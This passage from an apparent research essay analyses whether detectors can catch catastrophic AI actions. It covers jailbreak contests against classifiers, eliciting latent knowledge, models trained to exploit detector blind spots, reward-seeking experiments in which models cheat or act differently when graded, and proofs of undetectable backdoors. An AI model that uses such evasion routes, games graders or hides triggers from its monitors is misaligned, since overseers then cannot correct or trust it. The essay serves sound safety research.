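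They also greatly reduced the compute the system needs. In the final version, a simple formula called a linear probe screens every conversation, using activations that the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1 per cent to the compute used by one of its larger models. ARC's assumption that filtering every output would take too much compute is therefore wrong for detectors of this kind. It may still be right for a C that investigates at length. If each investigation takes a thousand times as much compute as the proposal, investigating 5.5 per cent of proposals still adds 55 times the original compute. The stronger classifier also receives only the conversations that the probe flags, so it cannot catch anything the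 probe misses.

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious failure, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and it took 30 hours to find. No attack worked on all eight. The result is impressive, but one failure is too little data to rank the designs. An earlier two-stage version had five serious failures in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, the final version would have had one failure or none about half the time. Even at the original design's rate, it would have done this well by luck about one time in nine.

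Attackers in a contest may also miss what specialists would find. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though one model took about 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute needed had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A delay of several hours may well stop most would-be misusers, but it is much weaker evidence that a system has no blind spots, since the institute eventually got past every one it tested.

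### The price of false alarms

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on a month of real traffic, where it would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop from the original system. The new design accounts for little of that drop, because the team's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent.

A refusal rate of one in 2,000 is probably acceptable for a commercial filter, but it would be far too high for ARC's purpose of telling a deceptive model from a benign one. If a deceptive model mistook a test for real use once in a billion inputs, alarms at that rate would be 500,000 times as common as its mistakes. Developers could train M to avoid most of the harmless outputs that set C off, so ARC has to assume that M could still be useful while almost never triggering C.

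As models become more dangerous, developers may choose to accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would have legitimate reasons to ask. The system sent blocked requests to a less capable model, which is a good safe fallback for answering questions because users still get some help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a similar tradeoff in cybersecurity, where a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

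Some of these false alarms have little to do with the quality of the classifier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity in 2026 and found about 35 research efforts that might be cause for concern. It could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm, and those in its published case studies were working scientists. One had asked how bird flu adapts to mammals. That question matters both to people preparing for a pandemic and to anyone hoping to start one, and even the most careful reading of the conversation can't establish which of them is asking.

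The labels also measure harm only indirectly. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, language models graded each answer by how much of the expected detail it contained. The AI Security Institute warns that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The classifiers detect forbidden content whose general form is already known to the people who write the rules. ARC's detector would also have to recognise dangerous actions that nobody has thought to forbid.

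### Overseers who lack the facts

The person watching Pong could see the paddle, and Redwood's contractors could tell when a character got hurt. Many of a powerful AI system's decisions would be harder to judge. Ziegler thinks people could evaluate many of them reasonably well if they could look years into the future and if nobody had optimised the decisions to fool them, but people will usually have neither advantage.

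Researchers call one part of this difficulty informed oversight. To judge an action reliably, an overseer needs to know whatever the system knew about the action when it chose it, even if the overseer is more capable than the system. For example, a senior engineer might approve a junior colleague's unsafe bridge design because the drawings don't show that the ground under one pier floods every spring. The junior engineer knows this from visiting the site. An AI system could likewise know something from its training data, or from a long calculation, that doesn't appear in its proposal.

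An overseer can become informed either by being capable enough to rediscover everything relevant that M knows or by getting access to M's knowledge. Christiano's 2016 proposal relied mostly on capability, since it called for a C more competent than M. Developers can arrange this while M is weak, but if M is the most capable model in the world, they would have to assemble a stronger overseer out of weaker parts.

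### A weaker model with advantages

The default plan of the Alignment Research Center is to have a weaker AI system that developers trust examine each action of the stronger M. The weaker model would get four advantages to make up for being less capable:

- It could have more time to think than M, so that it could study each part of the action in detail.
- It could question M about what each part is for and check the answers for inconsistencies.
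- It could run experiments to test M's claims and look for side effects.
- It could be cautious and flag anything it did not understand.

Extra time helps the weaker model most when it can judge the parts of a plan one by one. It helps less when every part is harmless and the danger comes from the combination. Questioning M works if lies are hard to keep consistent. Each new answer has to fit with all the others, but a more capable M is better at inventing a story that fits. M could also tell the truth about every part and leave out the one consequence that nobody asked about.

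Experiments give the weaker model evidence that does not depend on M's honesty. If M's answer is that a compound breaks down in sunlight, somebody can leave a sample by a window and give the weaker model the result. But nobody can safely test whether a plan would be disastrous by carrying it out. Caution is always possible, but it has drawbacks, and Fable 5's launch is a good example of them.

ARC describes two ways the plan could fail. One is a blind spot, a catastrophe the weaker model has no chance of recognising. A deceptive M that knows about the blind spot can cause that catastrophe and still appear benign.

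A deceptive M that does not know C's blind spots would sometimes choose a catastrophe that C can detect, and that would show up in the estimate. Developers might therefore benefit from keeping M ignorant of how C works. This would be difficult if M were more capable than C, and training M on C's verdicts would teach M about C's weaknesses.

The other failure is that the weaker model flags something harmless. ARC thinks that some harmless actions might fool the weaker model as adversarial examples fool image classifiers. A benign M could produce such actions by accident. Suppose this happens once in ten billion inputs, a deceptive M mistakes a test for real use once in a billion inputs, and the weaker model recognises one in a hundred of the resulting catastrophes. C would then correctly flag the deceptive M once in 100 billion inputs. The benign and deceptive M would both also set off the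 false alarms, so C would flag the deceptive one only 10 per cent more often in total. Even with a perfect estimator, developers would have no obvious way to tell which one they had.

Making the weaker model more cautious reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second. More time, better questions and more experiments could reduce both, so these advantages seem more promising to develop. Adding mechanistic anomaly detection, as ARC hopes to do, would also help with both if anyone can make it work.

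### The diamond and the cameras

ARC's best-known example of an overseer who lacks the facts is the SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. Developers train it to take actions after which the diamond looks safe to them on cameras and other sensors. If somebody tampers with the sensors, a thief can take the diamond while the cameras still show it in place. The SmartVault may well have information about what happened, since it has to track events in the room to do its job. Getting it to report that information to the developers is a case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

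The natural method is to train a second part of the system, a reporter, to answer "Is the diamond there?" People label many episodes by looking at the camera pictures, and reward the reporter for agreeing with their labels. But this training could produce either a reporter that answers truthfully from the SmartVault's own information or one that predicts what a person would conclude from the cameras.

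| What happened | Honest reporter | Reporter that predicts people | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the cameras work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond and the cameras work | No | No | No |
| A thief took the diamond and faked the picture | No | Yes | Yes |

The reporters give the same answers in the first two cases, so labelling more of those examples can't distinguish them. They differ only in the third case, where the label is wrong, so training on it would favour the reporter that predicts what people would say. Careful labelling doesn't help, because a person who looks at a perfect fake for 20 minutes still sees a diamond. The labelling errors in Road Runner took 20 minutes to fix because the truth was visible on the screen.

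Developers could add more sensors, which would expose some thefts that the cameras missed, but the table would still apply to any thief able to fake the new sensors too. They could also stage thefts and label those episodes correctly, since they would know the diamond was gone. The reporter that predicts people would score worse on these episodes. Staging thefts seems worth doing, but it covers only the kinds of tampering that developers can think of and carry out. ARC says a key difficulty of ELK is the lack of sophisticated tampering attempts to train on. It looked for training methods that would carry over from simple cases to sophisticated ones, and concluded that the methods it had considered would not always do so.

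A catastrophe detector that learns from human labels has the same weakness. Developers want it to learn whether a plan is harmless, but their labels record only whether the plan looked harmless to them. The two match on every plan that people understand. But a detector that learned to predict the labels would approve a plan that M designed to mislead people, just as its trainers would. Better classifiers and more labels bring a detector closer to human judgement, which fails on such plans. This weakness is probably the critics' strongest reason for calling detection the hard core of the problem.

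### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Anthropic's classifiers show that a smaller model can usefully judge a larger one. The classifier that had two serious failures in 226,000 attempts was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and it guarded the much more capable Claude Opus 4. A small model can recognise dangerous instructions that it could not have written.

Hiding the harm from the classifier also made the larger model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguise on a set of difficult science questions. Opus 4 answered 74 per cent correctly without a disguise, but only 49 per cent with one method and 32 per cent with the other. If every disguise reduced accuracy this much, a weak judge could remain effective against a much stronger model. But the difference between the two methods suggests that some disguises will do less damage, and the team expects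 attackers to find them.

The linear probe tests something closer to informed oversight, because it reads the model's internal activations as well as using its output. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two made different mistakes. Combining them worked much better than using either one, and better than combining two separate classifiers that read only the text. The team estimates that, for an openly available model, even a small separate classifier needs about 20,000 times as much computation as the probe for each word or piece of a word. So a judge with access to the model's internals can notice things that a judge without it misses, with almost no extra computation.

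The probe does not solve ELK, however. Its training labels came from another classifier, so it may have learned to predict what that classifier would call harmful. For known weapons, this is nearly the same as recognising harm. These results don't show what the probe would do if the model knew an answer was dangerous but the labels called it safe. The tests also involved misuse by human users rather than scheming by the model, which had no plan of its own to hide.

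Debate is a proposal for giving a weak judge facts it lacks. Two copies of a strong model argue in front of the judge, one defending an action and the other attacking it, and each earns a reward for winning. The attacker is as capable as the defender, so it may have information about the flooded ground under the bridge, and mentioning it would help it win. The judge only has to confirm what the attacker points out. This could fail if the two copies cooperate against the judge, or if the judge cannot recognise the flaw even after a full explanation.

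Researchers can test debate by giving the debaters information that they withhold from the judge. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often the judge reaches it. This measures whether argument can make up for facts the judge has not seen. It is weaker evidence about facts the judge could not understand. To score a judge on those, the researchers would need the answers to questions that are too hard for them as well.

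## What happens when a model is optimised against its detector

The Road Runner agent, which was trained only to score points, took 16 million frames to reach the one part of the screen where its Blocker failed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plan puts far more pressure on the detector, C, because developers repeatedly adjust the model, M, to lower the rate at which C fires. This training rewards M for exploiting any weakness in C as well as for behaving better.

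### How training selects what the detector misses

Suppose that, before training, 1,000 of every million actions M proposes are catastrophic, and C flags 990 of them. Developers who test C at this point will measure a catch rate of 99 per cent. They then train M until C stops firing. If training removes exactly the catastrophic actions that C flags, ten per million remain. M now proposes a hundredth as many catastrophic actions as before, but C catches none of those that remain.

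The real number could be lower or higher than ten. M might generalise from the 990 examples and stop taking the other ten actions as well. Or, if the catastrophic actions helped M earn reward on its task, M might switch to versions that C misses. The rate could then stay near 1,000 per million while C detects none of them. Developers who see only C's outputs cannot tell these outcomes apart.

Biologists describe this kind of selection with the Price equation. It gives the change in a trait's average level over one generation as Cov(w, z)/w̄, where z is the trait, w is fitness and w̄ is average fitness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In a toy experiment, the reward depended on an action's quality but not on a second trait correlated with quality.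 The second trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes.

With a detector, the worrying traits are those that make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose a fifth of M's plans contain misleading reassurance. These pass C 90 per cent of the time, and the rest pass 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies a plan's probability by its chance of passing. The share of plans with misleading reassurance then grows from 20 to 22 per cent in the first round and to about 72 per cent after 20 rounds, even though nobody has rewarded M for misleading anyone.

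The toy experiment also implies that selection cannot increase or decrease a trait that no response displays, however strongly the trait would correlate with reward. A plan to misbehave when the factors of RSA-2048 appear is such a trait, because nothing M does in training displays it. Selection would not change the plan even if C were perfect.

### Models that learn to please a grader

A detector used in training is a grader, meaning a process that scores a model's outputs. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, as Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains.

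In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models side with graders or with the developer by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first used it in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap.

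The team measured this at several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On three harmless coding styles, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed fairly close to zero. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more obedient.

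The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. Whether the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task made little difference to its behaviour early in training, but a large difference late in training.

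Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose habits they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. On one coding style, this version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model, which Redwood thought had a weaker tendency to cheat, changed much less.

The researchers planted the beliefs in these experiments, and most of the behaviour they measured was harmless, so the results do not show a model hiding catastrophes from a detector. They do bear on what a perfect C could achieve. If C is never wrong and M has learned to score well with it, M will avoid catastrophes as long as it believes that C, or something like it, is scoring its actions. Under ARC's plan, C is too slow to run on everything M does in use, so that belief will often be false. Højmark and colleagues warn that training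 against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes about rewards and leave its underlying preferences unchanged. This supports the defenders' claim that a hard problem remains after detection, but it also makes that problem look harder.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests how narrow the effect of such training can be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating, and the resulting model cheated often. It did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, but it did worse on the same kinds of test when the context made clear that a grader was scoring it. Developers would fear the reverse from a model trained against C, which might behave well only when graded. In both cases,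 the model's behaviour depends on whether the context suggests grading, so testing it in one situation is weak evidence of how it behaves in the other.

Training could produce reward-seeking because working out what the grader will score highly can earn reward on every type of task, whereas a habit suited to one type earns reward only on that type. *Physics of RL* explores this in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very unlikely at the start. For each tenfold drop in that starting probability, the variety of tasks must be multiplied by a roughly constant factor for reward-seeking to dominate.

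If real models behave like the toy model, training M against C on a wider range of inputs would cover more of the situations in which M might fail, but it would also make M more likely to learn about C instead of learning to avoid catastrophes. The argument for this so far rests on the mathematics of the toy model, not on experiments with a catastrophe detector.

### How weak a detector can be

In a discussion under the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) 2024 post, a critic asked whether estimation avoids these difficulties. If training a model against a detector fails because the model learns to fool it, the critic argued, then training the model to lower the estimated rate at which the same detector fires should fail too. Both the estimator and the detector would have to be robust to this training. An ARC researcher agreed that the detector must be reasonably robust, but thought at least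 a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough.

Suppose model M causes a catastrophe once in a million uses and detector C catches one catastrophe in a million. C then raises a correct alarm at a rate of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹² per use. Developers would need to run M and C about three trillion times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one correct alarm. But a sufficiently precise estimator could calculate this rate from the structure of M and C, and developers could train M to reduce it. If C can't detect any of M's catastrophes, the rate is 10⁻⁶ × 0 = 0, and no estimator can help.

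The reply is a bound on the rate of catastrophe. Let p be the true rate of catastrophe, s the rate at which C fires, and c C's lowest chance of catching any catastrophe. Then s is at least c × p, so p is at most s/c. This holds whatever M learns about C, because c is already C's chance of catching the catastrophe it is worst at catching. If c is one in a million, developers must push s below 10⁻¹⁶ to guarantee that p is below one in ten billion. If c is zero, a low s doesn't limit p.

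Progress towards that target could be very misleading. If M causes a catastrophe once in a million uses and C initially catches half of them, C correctly fires at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per use. Training could reduce this by a factor of 500,000, to 10⁻¹², just by shifting M to catastrophes that C almost never catches, without changing how often catastrophes happen. Only the next factor of 10,000, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁶, would have to come from making M safer.

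If C always gives the same verdict on the same action, it has no one-in-a-million chance of catching that action. It catches it either every time or never, and M can settle on an action that C never catches. A C made of language models can avoid this, because they generate words partly at random and so might reach a different verdict on a second attempt. But that randomness also gives almost any action, even a harmless one, some chance of setting C off. If C flags a plan for a doomsday device once in a million times and flags harmless plans just as often, M gains nothing by switching to the harmless plans. C therefore has to flag catastrophes more often than it flags comparable harmless actions. In the example above, its false alarms would have to be rarer than one in a trillion for the signal to stand out.

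Developers could raise c by having C reason for longer, but that makes the estimate harder because the estimator must analyse M and C together. If C is a 50-layer network that writes 10,000 words of reasoning, with one pass per word, the estimator must follow up to 500,000 layers in sequence. In ARC's contest, ARC's own method had lost almost all its advantage over sampling by 32 layers. The critic also doubted that anyone could show that a long chain of reasoning always ends in "no catastrophe", because a useful C must give weight to warning signs along the way.

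In tentative replies, ARC said it expected the step from a single pass to a long chain to be smaller than it looks, because estimating even a single pass probably requires methods that can handle the concepts a network uses. ARC also noted that a model's own reasoning stays coherent as it gets longer, so something must keep errors from building up, and an estimator might be able to use the same thing. But it conceded that everything was not very likely to work out as hoped.

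### Theorems about filters and backdoors

Everything in the bound depends on c being above zero. Cryptography provides examples where, for practical purposes, it is not.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves several theorems about filters that see a model's prompts or outputs but not its internals. The main theorem, on prompt filters, is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter can tell from the innocent ones if the filter runs significantly faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that the sender can seal quickly but nobody else can open without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working at once. Two more theorems cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual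 standard for an efficient program. In one, the model shares a secret key with malicious users, and in the other it has a public key they can use.

ARC's C judges actions and may run for a thousand times as long as M, so the main theorem does not apply to it. The theorem on output filters is much closer to C's case. For every model, there is a second model that takes about as long to run and produces harmful outputs, and no efficient filter can tell these outputs from those of the first model, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. An efficient C would therefore flag the harmful outputs at almost the same rate as the harmless ones, and developers could not use even the one-in-a-million chance.

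However, what counts as harmful is chosen in the theorem's proof, along with the second model. An output's harm there depends on a hidden message that would take an infeasible amount of computation to recover. It is hard to see how a real doomsday device could work like this, since something in the world would have to recover the message before any harm was done. A large plan whose long-run effects nobody can calculate in advance is a more realistic worry, but the theorem does not show that such plans are equally hard to judge.

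Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main theorem is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This is right if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. But the theorems don't show that a model produced by ordinary training would defeat a good filter, and they leave open what a detector with access to M's weights could do.

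Access to the weights is not always enough, though. A backdoor makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant one in any classifier so that people who can only run the classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor can also survive further training, so developers could not count on removing it by training M a little more.

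The same work also shows that, for two simple types of network, a malicious trainer can run the standard algorithm on the genuine data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then tell the network from a clean one, even with access to the weights, the data and the random numbers. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and the other assumes that it is hard to find a planted group in a random network of connections.

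The result matters for C as well as for M. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if a training method for perfectly robust classifiers existed, someone could put an undetectable backdoor in it. Nobody could tell the resulting classifier from a robust one, but a slight change to any input could make it give the wrong answer. Developers who let an untrusted person or AI system train C could end up with a detector like this.

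### When a defender can win

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and two other ARC researchers asked an easier question. A defender does not have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether the input it has just received is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from some class of functions.
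2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the second function with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, how well it can detect a backdoor depends on the VC dimension of the class. This measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender's chance of error is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50 per cent it would get by guessing. With a VC dimension of a million and a backdoor that changes one input in a billion, that is roughly one in a thousand, up to a constant factor. The defender achieves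 this by repeatedly learning a new function from small samples of the old one's behaviour. The samples will usually miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so a majority vote among the new functions shows what f would have done.

Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a fast defender can protect it. But they prove that no fast defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are programs built from a manageable number of logic gates. A fast defender can do hardly any better than chance on this class. The proof assumes that two things exist: one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong method of scrambling programs. Since large neural networks can imitate such circuits, no fast method can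 be expected to work on every possible network.

Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and each ending gives an answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of them reach any given ending n questions deep. A backdoor that changes the answer on very few inputs must therefore involve a very deep ending in either the original tree or the backdoored one. In a tree with 1,000 endings, an ordinary input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an ending 30 or more questions deep, so the defender can count the questions and reject inputs that get that far. This takes no longer than running the tree once and uses no examples of its behaviour. ARC hopes to find something similar for neural networks, although their structure is much harder to read.

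The defender's advantage depends on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that an undetectable backdoor would be too easy to insert if the attacker could choose the trigger. A deceptive M might choose its own trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, so even the positive results would not protect developers against it.

### What ordinary training does not supply

The negative results also depend on conditions that ordinary training does not necessarily meet. Goldwasser's trainer holds a secret key or tampers with random numbers. The attacker in the circuit theorem runs a function through a scrambling program. Ball and colleagues' models contain machinery for recovering hidden messages. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which changes its weights in many small steps to improve its score. That procedure does not obviously produce a cryptographic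 lock.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves part of this argument. Suppose an attacker can influence training only by labelling examples as triggers or non-triggers. Any training procedure that installs the backdoor must then learn the trigger condition from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the procedure and learn the condition too. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install the backdoor.

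Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theorem. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret key was easy to recover, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to recover.

This is only partly reassuring for catastrophe detection. The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which developers facing a deceptive M don't have. Kaneko also distinguishes learning the condition from noticing that a backdoor exists. M could also reach its signal by reasoning instead of learning it from labels. For example, any model that can multiply can check the factors of RSA-2048, even if no training example mentions them.

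So the theorems rule out a method that reads every possible set of finished weights, but they don't show that trained models are unreadable. A developer could reasonably bet that most models produced by ordinary training are readable enough. ARC would rather not depend on that bet, because it wants an estimator that still works when M is optimised to defeat it.

### Watching the model learn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore hopes to follow the training process and record structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. In the rough version described in a 2026 ARC post, whenever M learns a new fact, a second process adds it to the information the estimator uses. Suppose M learns that a certain compound improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. If M later plans to use the compound to cause harm, the estimator will have the same fact and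 should count the plan as a catastrophe. ARC accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that developers know to be honest.

If it worked, this would help with detection as well as estimation. Many of C's blind spots exist because M has information that C lacks, and a record of everything M has learned would supply it. The record would also capture the secret key in the backdoor theorems when the key enters during training. It would not help with tampered random numbers, since inspection does not reveal the tampering, but developers can avoid that problem by generating the numbers themselves. It would also miss facts that M picks up after training, from a document it reads or an experiment it runs, unless developers kept the second process running for as long as M was in use.

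The Alignment Research Center's other hope is to change the training target so that the model M is penalised for passing the detector C in a suspicious way. Developers would first make C good enough that M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then build an explanation of why C usually doesn't flag M's outputs, and an anomaly detector A that returns 1 when C doesn't flag an output for some other reason. Training would lower the average of max(C, A) instead of the average of C, so an output would count against M if either detector flagged it.

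This would close a blind spot in C if M could reach it only through unusual reasoning. Whether it works depends heavily on when developers build the explanation. If M has already learned to fool C by then, fooling C may be part of the usual reason C raises no alarm, so A would not fire. Training would also favour versions of M that evade A, just as it favours versions that evade C. Nobody has yet shown how serious either problem is.

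Other researchers have begun training models against simpler internal signals. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes work published in November 2026 by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Goodfire gave models mathematical puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. With ordinary rewards, the models learned to look at the answers almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to find signs of cheating in the models' activations, and penalised those signs during training. Goodfire says the technique sharply reduces cheating.

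That is encouraging, because training against a detector could have taught the models to cheat without setting off the probe. But Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems, and a probe can detect only concepts researchers have already identified. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more reliable, but larger models may also have more ways to reach the same result without using the pattern a probe detects.

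Developers could guard against this by keeping a second detector out of training and using it only to check the finished model. If its blind spots differ from those of the first, it will catch some of what training has selected for. But developers can use the second detector only a limited number of times, because whenever they retrain M after it fires, or discard one version of M and keep another that passed, they also select for behaviour that this detector misses.

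## Avoiding catastrophe without recognising it

Most plans described so far need a detector that never misses a catastrophe. Some researchers have looked for ways to keep a system safe without anyone judging whether a particular action is catastrophic. If one of these worked for a powerful AI system, detection could not be the hard core of alignment, because developers could leave it unsolved. But each method needs something in place of the detector, and supplying it may take much of the same knowledge as building the detector.

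### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove even a backdoor that no efficient test can find. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does, and gives a wrong answer on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times, with a new u each time, and takes the most common result, the chance of error falls to about 1 per cent, even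 though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose right answers are close to a linear function. Suppose the right answer is 2x + 1, and an attacker has changed the model's answer at x = 9 to 100. The defender asks about two random inputs instead, say 3 and 5, and gets 7 and 11. The line through those points gives 19 at x = 9, which is correct. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median protects against a few corrupted answers. When the input is a list of n numbers, the defender picks two points on a line with the real input, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The number of questions doesn't grow with n, but small errors in the model's ordinary answers can grow by a factor of about 20n.

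Another method works when the inputs are strings of yes-or-no values. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of yeses in some chosen set of positions is odd or even. Suppose the right answers are close to a function whose weights are all either zero or fairly large. Any model that is accurate enough on average must then give large weights to the same parities, whatever else the attacker did to it. The defender uses the suspect model only to list those parities, then measures their weights from honest data. This works for shallow decision trees, among other functions.

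In each case the defender's final answers are essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample, but has to assume that the right answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that when the right answers have no structure, the suspect model helps the defender no more than some extra examples would.

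These methods would work even against a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, because the defender gives the model random inputs and never the real one. But nobody knows of a structure like this that fits the right answers to engineering problems. The cleaned-up model can also still be wrong on a small share of inputs, which is not good enough if a single mistake can be catastrophic. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen for fraud. Cleaning the model could stop the supplier from choosing whose fraud goes unnoticed, but the model would still miss some fraud.

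The defender no longer has to detect anything, but needs to know a lot about what right answers look like in ordinary cases. That is much easier than recognising rare disasters that somebody has tried to hide, so this work gives limited support to the defenders' view.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that for classification, a defender can neutralise malicious inputs if and only if it can detect them, which fits Tramèr's result for images. For tasks with many acceptable outputs, it constructs two cases where a defender can neutralise malicious inputs but provably cannot detect them. Proposing plans also has many acceptable outputs, but the constructed cases rely on elaborate cryptography, so they show only that neutralising without detecting is possible.

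### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar cases

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell replace the detector with a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them and learns only from the mentor's answers. Over a long enough run, it should be almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

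The mentor only has to act safely, whereas the person who watched the Atari games had to recognise danger, which can be much harder. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a mentor may not recognise that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if developers would trust the mentor never to take those actions by accident.

The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did for a different input, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. They call this local generalization.

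For example, suppose an agent either dismisses each spot on an X-ray or orders a biopsy, based only on the spot's size. Let L be 0.01 per millimetre, so copying an answer from a spot 1 mm larger or smaller adds at most one percentage point of risk. The agent picks an action, then finds the nearest size for which the mentor chose that action. If that size differs from the current spot's by more than 0.1 mm, the agent asks the mentor. So far the mentor has dismissed a 2 mm spot and ordered a biopsy for a 5 mm one.

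- A 2.05 mm spot arrives and the agent plans to dismiss it. The mentor dismissed one only 0.05 mm smaller, so the agent goes ahead. The extra risk is at most 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000.
- A 3.4 mm spot arrives and the agent plans to dismiss it. The nearest dismissed spot is 1.4 mm smaller, so the agent asks, and the mentor orders a biopsy.
- A 3.45 mm spot arrives. If the agent plans a biopsy, it can rely on the last answer. If it plans to dismiss the spot, it has to ask again.

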